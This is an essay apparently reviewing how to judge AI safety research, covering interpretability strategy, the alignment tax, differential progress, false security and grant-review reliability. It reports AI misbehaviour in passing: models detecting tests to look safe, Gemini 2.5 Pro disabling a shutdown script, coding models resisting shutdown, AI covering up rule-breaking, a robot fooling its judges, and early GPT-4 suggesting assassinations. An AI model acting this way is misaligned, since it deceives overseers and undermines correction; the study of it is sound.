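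The main obstacle was superposition. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts and its activity is hard to interpret. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his team's work at the time as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first challenge to resolve.

The most popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. The activity at any point inside a language model is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that approximately rebuilds this list by combining a few entries from a very large dictionary. If each entry stood for one concept and the rebuilt list were exact, a researcher could read off what the model was representing. Researchers scored autoencoders on how few entries they used and how closely the rebuilt list matched the original.

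Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with the best available reconstruction would usually leave the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through the whole model would mean doing this at several layers. He added that most papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small.

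Some people had doubts before this. When Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptic opened by arguing that existing explanations left most of a model's performance unexplained, so the field was probably far from useful, but added that it is hard to be confident a new field won't work.

### Google DeepMind changes course

By 2025 Nanda, who led the interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed with much of this. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) then announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks.

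They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thought they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what they hoped. The autoencoders' error fell but stayed well above zero, and nobody could say what that meant. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector, but this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They did well at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows anything about the person or place in a question.

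A case from Anthropic impressed them more. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team of five found a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this direction came from comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

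Nanda and colleagues note that the subtracted direction might contain something related to bad behaviour, so that subtracting it caused what it seemed to reveal. They doubt this happened. If they are right, researchers who understood very little of the model repaired a safety test that had stopped working.

They recommend starting with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then finding a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that would count as real progress towards that goal. In one such task, one team trains a hidden goal into a model and a second team tries to discover it. They also recommend trying simple tools first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions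 took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain the resistance in every model.

This approach leaves some hard problems alone for now. Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but they think people know too little about what such models will look like to study them productively, so they would usually wait. Someone who accepts the hard-parts argument would say this admits that the method cannot solve the most important problems. Nanda and colleagues would answer that researchers lose years when they start early on a system nobody can describe.

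They conceded that short projects might trade breakthroughs for quick wins, and said that part of the field should keep doing research driven by curiosity. Their claim was about what the next researcher to join should work on. They think interpretability attracts people who like beautiful explanations, so it will have too many of them even without encouragement.

### How the odds of disaster affect the argument

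In the comments on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that planning backwards from impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans with an impact within ten years. Ngo wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people predict whether a safety method will work. He thought there was too much engineering, and too much work whose main result was a memo to persuade politicians.

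Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress everywhere comes from small improvements. He thought methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

Shah then suggested why the two of them disagreed. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the world gets better prepared, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the present chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so the same improvement is worth roughly 25 times as much to the optimist. People who think the odds are about even should therefore want almost anything that helps, while those who think disaster nearly certain have good reason to dismiss small improvements and look for something that is unlikely to work but would help a great deal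 if it did.

Ngo doesn't fit this pattern. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% but still expects little from engineering, because he thinks it helps only with luck and can easily do harm. He considered agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability almost the only robustly good parts of AI safety. Shah found this pessimism about engineering odd given Ngo's estimate of the risk, and on the S-curve it is. Ngo's position makes more sense if people can't tell which small changes are improvements, but he and Shah never settled whether people can.

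### The defence of the ambitious version

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compared pragmatic work to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives the programmer little information and a misleading picture. He compared full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because advanced AI will probably look very different from current models.

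This is the hard-parts argument, but Gao also agreed that research needs feedback, and said that ambitious interpretability already had it. A researcher can test the claim that certain components, called a circuit, produce a behaviour by replacing the activity of every other component with its average. If the behaviour disappears, the explanation was incomplete.

He measured progress against a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads. These heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each has 64 channels, so the circuit included over 1,500, and the explanation still left out a large part of the network. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

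The comparison favours Gao's team somewhat, because they trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao acknowledged this and guessed that his methods would extend to existing models. Until someone shows that they do, his result is good evidence that people can understand a network designed to be interpretable, but weaker evidence that they can understand the networks companies sell.

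One commenter doubted that the goal made sense, because models absorb more detail from the world than any human mind can hold. The commenter also asked what would make the work more ambitious than pragmatic interpretability if it aimed only to answer particular questions more reliably. In response to the broader pessimism, Chris Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them and can inspect every part, and that biologists have not given up. But biologists do not claim to understand an organism completely, so his comparison supports ambition more than it supports Gao's definition of success.

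Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for continuing the ambitious work. If developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to decide how to train a model, they gradually select for models that behave badly without triggering the signal. This limits how useful any such signal can become. Someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct that cause instead.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to how the DeepMind approach measures progress. Interpretability takes more effort than methods that look only at a model's outputs, but pragmatists judge both by the same scores. Over time, the projects that survive are the ones that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model better. The warning is fair, though Nanda and colleagues do allow tasks that measure understanding directly, such as finding a hidden goal.

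Late in 2026 the ambitious side received unexpected encouragement. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped make superposition a central concern, argued that networks mostly don't use it. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) reports that Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. He also found that the dictionary entries produced by sparse autoencoders were mostly copies of existing neurons. If this holds up, much of the work on sparse autoencoders addressed a problem that hardly existed, and full understanding may be more achievable than DeepMind's team concluded. Africa calls this a working hypothesis for now.

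### Anthropic follows, for a different reason

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a full understanding of models. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises.

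Nanda's team had been disappointed by its results. Lindsey starts with why the work is needed. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that broke the rules. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and be able to explain it to the public.

He also worries that models are becoming harder to monitor from outside. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

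That complicates DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest tool. Reading Gemini's written reasoning explained its behaviour in 2025, but this method works only while models write down what matters. Gao had predicted that many pragmatic methods would break at some point, and this one seems to be weakening within a year. Lindsey's response is still pragmatic. He treats looking inside models as more urgent than before, and he wants tools for it that people can use soon, without waiting for a complete account of how models work.

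### Braun and Shlegeris on ambitious failures

In May 2026, between the two announcements, Dan Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that had not worked out (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026). He wished the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious, and thought jobs and funding discouraged this. He also thanked people whose projects others could see were going nowhere, unless those projects were likely to do active harm.

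Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". He thought the people who went into it would have done more good elsewhere; he wasn't referring to any capability gains it may have caused. He also thought the field's appearance of ambition had made the research itself worse, and wished it had become pragmatic sooner or been more careful in claiming progress towards its ambitious goals.

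Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had tried its ambitious approach, but he could not name an ambitious direction that he wanted people to encourage more. Braun named several, including some interpretability work, agent foundations and the theory of deep learning. He concluded that he saw a larger gap than Shlegeris did between the expected value of ambitious and incremental work.

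Shlegeris didn't estimate how much was lost, which depends on what the interpretability researchers would otherwise have done. Many researchers were involved, since Wiblin describes a field that grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Nanda and colleagues believe that the skills these people learned transfer well to other safety problems, which would reduce the loss. But their favourite example gives this view little support, because the long effort on sparse autoencoders had produced nothing that worked better than a single pair of prompts. Anyone who thinks those years were necessary to train the people who thought of the simple fix will be less troubled than Shlegeris.

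The two agreed that jobs reward incremental work, because AI companies steer people towards their current problems, but they disagreed about funding. Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving joined in to say that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is about a ninth of what the foundation committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, although the periods differ and he may have missed some grants. These grants are consistent with Braun's view that an ambitious researcher could earn ten times as much at a lab, and that proposals without short-term milestones are very hard to judge.

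Ngo, unlike Braun, thinks that trying to be more ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting results that they don't yet know how to scale up. He would rather encourage creative and beautiful research, and expects the important discoveries to come from that.

### Signs that an approach has stalled

The clearest rule comes from Nanda and colleagues, who say researchers should explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, then look for a proxy task on which the new insight makes a measurable difference. A researcher who can't find one may extend the period once and should then try something else. Good evidence has to make sense to people outside interpretability. Changing the model's internal activity should change what the model does, so it isn't enough that a dictionary entry looks as though it represents awareness of being tested.

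Nanda and colleagues allow longer periods for slow experiments, and one of their own examples suggests that the rule can be too strict. A team supervised by Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character, which led to measurable tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to trick. Nanda and colleagues admit that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had insisted on a task from the start. They attribute its success to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

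People who start with the hardest part don't take a steady flow of good results as proof that an approach is making progress. Ngo's two marks of scientific work are that it could explain something fundamental about intelligence and that its success would be knowable in advance. By his standard, an approach that keeps improving its scores without coming closer to either has stalled, even if it has passed every two-week check.

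Gao looks for movement towards stricter tests of understanding. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones, so a zero there doesn't count against an approach. A run of impressive papers that all use the weaker tests would be a bad sign, and he warns that the field already rewards this, because a more rigorous result often looks less impressive than an earlier, sloppier one. The commenter who supports him would call an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, even if it seems very limited today. This standard would stop impatient funders from dropping slow ideas too early, but it would also let themSupport a dead end for ten years. Gao's closest equivalent to a checkable milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and he sets no date for it.

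## Usefulness as a merit or as a warning sign

An approach that never reaches its main goal may still be worth the money. Even if nobody ever learns to read a whole language model the way a programmer reads code, interpretability researchers will still have built tools that help engineers find ordinary faults. Much safety research has side benefits like this, because an AI system that does what people want is safer and easier to sell. Some funders see these benefits as a reason to support an approach, while others take them as a sign that companies would pay for the work anyway and that it may bring dangerous systems sooner.

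### The alignment tax

A safety method reduces risk only if AI developers use it, and they are less likely to use one that makes their product worse. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safer, whether in accuracy, speed, money or time. If the tax is too high, developers may not use a method even if it works well in the laboratory.

Adversarial training, a defence for image classifiers, had this problem. An attacker can make a classifier mistake one object for another by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging small changes during training, and the classifier learns to get the altered pictures right. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) reported that this lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. For these reasons,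 most classifiers in real use were trained without it.

They think researchers can reduce such costs in advance, and cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature later usually costs more and is sometimes impossible. The internet is still less secure than it could be because the designers of many early protocols didn't build security in. A cheap method that is ready when designers make their main decisions may therefore prevent more harm than a better one that arrives later.

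Some safety goals make models less useful, and research may never change that. One is power-averseness, in which a model avoids gaining more power than its task requires. Hendrycks and Woodside expected it to make models less capable by restricting their options, and they questioned whether any military would want it without an international agreement.

### Adoption by choice and by law

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) defended RLHF as safety research, which some people in the field hesitated to call it because it also makes money. Anthropic argued that its work on later methods such as Constitutional AI would have been impossible without RLHF, and that honest, correctable models can help with alignment research. It also hoped that developers who saw safety work make a model more valuable would take safety more seriously and invest more in it and in looking for failures.

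In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and staff would resist their own incentives to speed up. The spread of RLHF partly answers this objection, but RLHF is the commercially valuable part of safety research. Safety teams are still a small share of the staff at large AI companies, so the success of RLHF doesn't seem to have led these companies to spend heavily on unprofitable safety methods.

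Critch thinks methods can also spread through "governance demand", his term for social and political pressure on companies to make AI produce or avoid some effect on society, such as pressure to make it fair. If researchers are ten years away from a technique that would satisfy the demand, companies can plausibly say that nobody could comply. That is harder if the technique is one year away, and harder still once a competitor uses it. Critch therefore advises computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and begin publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they are. A method required by law must be feasible, but it doesn't have to make money, and it can carry a higher alignment tax because every competitor bears the same one.

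Other benefits would remain even if the main aim failed. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has encountered before, might one day detect an AI pursuing a goal of its own, and in the meantime it could detect intruders in a computer network or an unfamiliar disease in a hospital. Critch doubted that agent foundations would help much directly, but rated it the most educational of his ten areas because it does the most to challenge the assumptions behind other safety work. Anthropic thought that if AI turned out to be easy to align, its research would still speed up good uses of AI and reduce some of the harm from present systems.

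These benefits matter most to a funder who isn't sure that the catastrophic risks are real. Companies or science agencies would pay for many of them anyway.

### What a public-interest funder adds

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise public-interest funders, such as governments, foundations and international bodies, on how to support alignment research. They think more useful AI is often good for society, but they object to funding work on it because the grants may have little counterfactual impact. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so they have probably made many of the easy discoveries, and a grant may pay for work that a company was about to do. The company could then spend the money it saved on making its models more capable.

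Companies have weaker reasons to reduce large-scale risks. A firm that spends heavily on reducing them may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Users notice when a chatbot improves, but nobody can see that a catastrophe has become less likely. A company may also keep much of the value its AI creates while bearing only a small part of the damage from a disaster, although Guest and colleagues did not try to measure this.

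They therefore advise public funders to favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. A funder with a larger budget runs out of the best opportunities and moves on to work with a lower ratio, so a foundation that spends $1 billion a year will reasonably support more commercially useful research than one that spends $10 million. Guest and colleagues' examples of a high ratio include power-averseness, anomaly detection and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the failure. Some of their reviewers disagreed with these examples.

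Taken literally, the ratio gives an extremely high score to a method that nobody has any commercial reason to use, because usefulness is the denominator. Power-averseness ranks high partly because it makes models less useful, which is also why companies may refuse to adopt it. A method that costs almost nothing to use but that no customer would pay for could satisfy both the funder and the developer. For example, a monitor that watches for unfamiliar behaviour without changing a model's answers would add little to sales, but a company could install it without losing any.

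### Differential progress

A useful method may do more harm than good if it also makes AI more dangerous. The usual guide is differential progress, the principle of advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. A capabilities externality is progress in capabilities that safety research causes as a by-product.

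Hendrycks and Mazeika showed how a good safety result can conceal a mere gain in general capabilities. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ordinary pictures and their ability to detect anomalies, and more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies too. A researcher who simply trains a more accurate classifier can therefore report a better safety score, even though the classifier is no safer than its accuracy would predict. To make differential progress, the researcher has to find a method that makes the classifier better at detecting anomalies than its accuracy would predict, and the plot showed that this is possible.

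They apply the same reasoning to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and an honest model asserts only what it believes. Making a model more accurate is ordinary capabilities research, so they advise safety researchers to focus on calibration and honesty. They are also wary of training models on human preferences, since people prefer smarter models.

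Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities without safety researchers' help. Anthropic disagreed because it thought that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to the human level, and that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. It acknowledged that working with large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. To limit this effect, it generally did not publish its capabilities research, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research before offering it to the public.

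Differential progress is hard to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but nobody knows how many points of honesty would make up for one point of accuracy. Their more cautious advice is to avoid improving general capabilities at all. Researchers who follow it don't have to make that comparison, but they have to give up much of the work that companies would adopt most readily.

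### Faster capabilities

Guest and colleagues describe four ways alignment research could increase risk, roughly in order of how much harm they expected from each. They worried most that it might advance capabilities more than safeguards, and they saw four routes by which this could happen.

The most direct route is through usefulness. A better product earns its developer more money to spend on training the next model, and its success attracts competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products. Useful AI systems also help people develop better ones.

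Safety research can also produce ideas that help build more capable models. Researchers who designed a way for language models to handle longer texts wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. Guest and colleagues doubted that such accidental contributions matter much overall, because so many people already look for these ideas on purpose.

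A third route is for capabilities researchers to get safety money by describing their work as alignment. Both kinds of research need similar skills and computers, and reasonable people can disagree about which kind a project is. Guest and colleagues thought this relabelling was most likely in large programmes with vague aims, and worried about loosely specified proposals for a "CERN for AI safety".

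People who warn about dangerous AI usually also claim that it will be very powerful, which may make others want to build it. Concern about large-scale risks partly motivated the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But AI's potential already gets so much public attention that a few more warnings may have little effect.

Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask applicants to explain in detail why a project would reduce risk, and have outside experts look for weaknesses in the explanation. This takes up experts' time, which is scarcer than money in AI safety. When findings help both safety and capabilities, researchers could also share them only with people who work on safeguards. But then fewer people can find mistakes in the research or build on it, so Guest and colleagues think secrecy will often be the wrong choice. To make warnings less likely to start a race, they suggest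 that companies promise to share the benefits of powerful AI, and that people sometimes avoid emphasising its military uses. With that restraint, though, officials may hear less about a real danger.

### False security

People may also believe that a safety method has worked when it hasn't. In an early experiment with human feedback, researchers wanted a robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded.

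A more capable system might fool its judges on purpose. In 2023, Guest and colleagues still described AI that pretends to share its developers' goals as hypothetical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later got a perfect score on tests that it could recognise, which makes such scores much less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model had hidden goals.

Even a method that fixes today's systems may lead governments to relax before anyone knows whether it will work on later ones. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened users. Guest and colleagues thought that Microsoft could have prevented the most blatant misbehaviour with RLHF, and that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The chatbot did little harm and showed many people that alignment was a problem, while RLHF would have hidden the problem and might not work on more capable systems.

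This argument resembles the objection that AI control reduces the chance of early warnings. It is persuasive only while failures do little harm. Leaving a chatbot's fault visible may be more useful than fixing it, but few people would say the same about an AI that runs a power station.

Companies may also deliberately encourage false confidence. Guest and colleagues use the term "safety-washing" for work that companies do mainly to look responsible, perhaps to avoid regulation or a boycott.

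Recommendations include having researchers state whether they expect a method to work on more capable AI, and having outside auditors assess high-risk systems. Auditors have less reason than the developer to find a system safe, but a model that recognises the developer's tests may also recognise the auditors' tests. Another recommendation is that companies be able to withdraw or restrict a system after release. A company can do this if people use the model through its website, but not once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. However, keeping the weights private prevents outside researchers from studying the model closely.

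### The dangerous valley

Research can do harm even if it works and everyone understands the result. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough that its developer gains from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

For example, suppose a developer gains 10 by deploying a system and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the developer's expected gain is 10 − 100p, so it deploys whenever the risk is below 10%. Society gains 20 from the deployment but would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe. Its expected gain is 20 − 2,000p, which is positive only when the risk is below 1%.

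| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 9% | +1 | Yes | −160 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −80 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Yes | +10 |

Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% lowers the value to society from 0 to −80, because the developer now deploys the system. Research that cuts the risk to 0.5% raises the value to +10. Once the system is in use, each further percentage point of risk reduction adds 20. Research is therefore harmful only when it lowers the risk from above 10% to somewhere between 1% and 10%.

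The argument depends on whether the developer would have held back at 15%. If it would have deployed anyway, perhaps for fear of a rival, society faced an expected loss of 280, and the same research is worth 200. So someone who believes that AI companies will deploy almost anything should worry less about the valley than someone who thinks they are fairly cautious. The valley would be a serious danger if developers released systems at a fixed reliability threshold, as Critch suggested and Christiano disputed.

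Developers can also enter the valley by mistake. A developer that believes the risk is 5% when it is really 15% will deploy, and society's expected loss will be 280.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences as one remedy. In this example, a regulator who refused permission above a 1% risk would keep society at 0 until researchers had made the system safe enough. But the regulator would have to tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk, which is very hard to do by testing. If the regulator mistook a 0.5% risk for a 2% risk, society would miss out on the gain of 10.

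Another remedy is a "windfall clause", which makes deployment less attractive to developers by requiring them to redistribute profits above some very high threshold. In the example, the developer would have to give up nine-tenths of its gain before its limit fell from 10% to 1%, and a company that expected to lose that much might never sign. Governments could also restrict access to the large clusters of chips needed to train powerful models, so that fewer companies could make a reckless decision. Guest and colleagues warn that this may concentrate power.

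### Serving a bad principal

Alignment research makes an AI system more likely to do what its principal wants. The principal is whoever the system is meant to obey, and if that is a totalitarian government, the research may help the government watch its citizens and stay in power. A badly aligned system might have been too unreliable or dangerous for the government to use.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way when a criminal misuses a company's chatbot, because the company is the principal and wants the chatbot to refuse. But whether it refuses depends largely on how the company has trained it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. When an outside tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named targets. Even if OpenAI never meant to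 release this version, it shows that a model can become better at following users' wishes and more dangerous at the same time.

Guest and colleagues want governments to prevent malicious groups from developing powerful AI, for example by denying them licences and large amounts of computing power. They consider it more important to stop such groups from getting the weights of other people's models. In 2023 it took only a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers to remove most of the safety features from a large language model whose weights were available. Stronger security and limits on publishing weights would make this harder, but they would also exclude honest researchers and small companies. These measures offer no protection if the bad principal is the government that issues the licences.

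Most of the remedies for the valley and for bad principals are laws or security measures. A funder of technical research can't put them in place, so the same grant may be a good idea in a country with effective licensing and a bad one elsewhere.

### Side-effect notes

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe 29 research directions that could help prevent human extinction, each with a short note on how it could go wrong. They wanted to change their field's habit of discussing only the benefits of its research, which a group of computer scientists they quote compared to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. They included directions that could do harm because excluding them would have left "a very empty document".

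Some of their concerns apply to all research on getting one AI system to serve one person. Such research might make competing developers more willing to deploy their systems. People might rely on AI so much that they lose skills. Methods that work only on weaker systems could create a false sense of security. Companies might release many systems, each serving a different person, before anyone understands how the systems will affect one another.

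Because of this last concern, Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Learning how one AI can serve one person helps researchers who will later study large groups of people and AI systems. But the same discovery can do harm if companies deploy it before that later research is done.

Other notes apply to only one research direction. Better transparency tools might let engineers build more complex systems than they could otherwise manage, and the tools might then fail on the most powerful ones. Another note concerns formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a requirement. If researchers publish every safety check, developers may fix only the faults that the checks catch, much as students can prepare for an exam whose questions they have already seen. Critch and Krueger recommend always withholding some checks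 from the developers of very high-stakes systems. This conflicts with the scientific practice of publishing methods, which lets others find errors in them.

The notes help a researcher think of possible harms, but they don't estimate how likely or large those harms are. Critch and Krueger say the notes are not forecasts, and they do not rank the directions. Critch later gave interpretability one of his highest scores despite the note about transparency. He said he might become less enthusiastic if all the work seemed to serve commercial or military purposes.

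### Risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet is a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Seven of its 15 questions ask for a written answer and the other eight have a box to tick. Most ticks are warning signs, but no single answer settles whether the work is worthwhile. The first eight questions concern how the research would make advanced AI safer, the next six concern capabilities, and the last is for anything else. Their sheet for the original paper on adversarial training includes these answers:

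| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How would the work reduce existential risk? | A powerful AI could exploit flaws in the goal it was given. Adversarial training might make such flaws harder to exploit. |
| Does it strongly trade off against capabilities or economic value? | Ticked, because it lowers accuracy and raises costs. |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It makes models harder to attack and reduces their ordinary accuracy. |
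| How could it speed up capabilities? | Other researchers found that a form of adversarial training improved language models, but it looked like a one-off gain. |
| Does it advance general capabilities? (four boxes) | None ticked. |

Adversarial training therefore passes on capabilities but fails on the alignment tax. A method gets a warning tick on the sheet if it makes AI either much less useful or much more capable, so only a fairly narrow range of work gets none. RLHF would get a tick for improving helpfulness.

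How strict the sheets are depends on who fills them in. At least two of the five examples concern papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write. One of these papers presents 25 text-based adventure games for measuring whether an AI behaves morally. When answering how it could speed up capabilities, they disclosed that they had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They ticked none of the boxes about capabilities because similar speed-ups already existed. That is a reasonable judgement, but a researcher who wanted to leave the boxes unticked could make the same argument about almost any small improvement.

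Their other paper is about anomaly detection. In its sheet, they acknowledge that totalitarian governments could use the method to strengthen their hold on power, but conclude that the benefits outweigh this risk. An outside reviewer might agree, but would have less motive to reach that conclusion.

The sheet has no direct question about whether partial success could persuade a company to deploy a system too early. Guest and colleagues suggest shorter questions that cover this better: how far a project reduces the risk of accidents and misuse, how far it increases those risks through any of the four mechanisms, and whether anyone can limit the increase. They also recommend that outside experts help answer them.

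### Stopping a programme

None of these tools can identify every harmful project in advance. Some people think this matters little because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. Funders can still close a field later, when they know more, but reviving a closed field requires finding and training new people. On this view, funders should keep supporting safety research even when unsure of its value.

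Others think a programme is often harder to stop once people earn a living from it, because they have reasons to defend it and outsiders may not know enough to overrule them.

Interpretability offers some evidence for each side. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both changed direction, but their own leaders made the decision and both teams kept working on interpretability. Shlegeris, an outsider, thought the field had changed too late.

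Ending a grant also doesn't undo finished work. Competitors can still read a published method, and companies will go on using it if it improves their products. A funder can end a two-year theory project with three researchers fairly easily, and little of the work is likely to be in commercial use by then. It would be much harder to close a new organisation with $160 million and a large staff, or to recall a training method that every frontier lab has adopted. Critch and Krueger accept that some approaches "may need to be cut short" if they have serious side effects, but funders are least able to cut short a useful method, since companies will pay to continue it.

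## Can anyone tell in advance which research will succeed?

All the views described so far assume that people can predict, to some extent, which research will succeed. Scoring approaches means estimating how much progress money will buy. People who start with the hardest part have to recognise a promising idea, and people who want quick feedback still have to choose what to test first. Hardly anyone has checked how accurate such judgements are in AI safety research. The best evidence comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has review scores and results for more than 100,000 grants, and from recent experiments on predicting the results of AI research.

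### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers reach unrelated verdicts on the same proposal, they can't both be good at predicting its success. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer et al., 2018) replicated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Each reviewer was self-consistent, but *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reported that reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

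This was a hard test because the NIH had eventually funded every one of the applications, some at once and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each judged three of 48 NIH proposals. Half of those proposals had been turned down, so reviewers who couldn't tell good from excellent might still have agreed on which were bad. Reviewers agree more at some funders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

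Discussion among reviewers helps less than it seems to. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. If staff at two foundations each discuss a grant until they agree, both groups may become much more confident, but in different conclusions.

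*Registered report protocol* points out that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see how disagreement related to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors. Most of the effects were small, so a funder probably can't get rid of disagreement by picking more experienced reviewers.

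### Scores and later results

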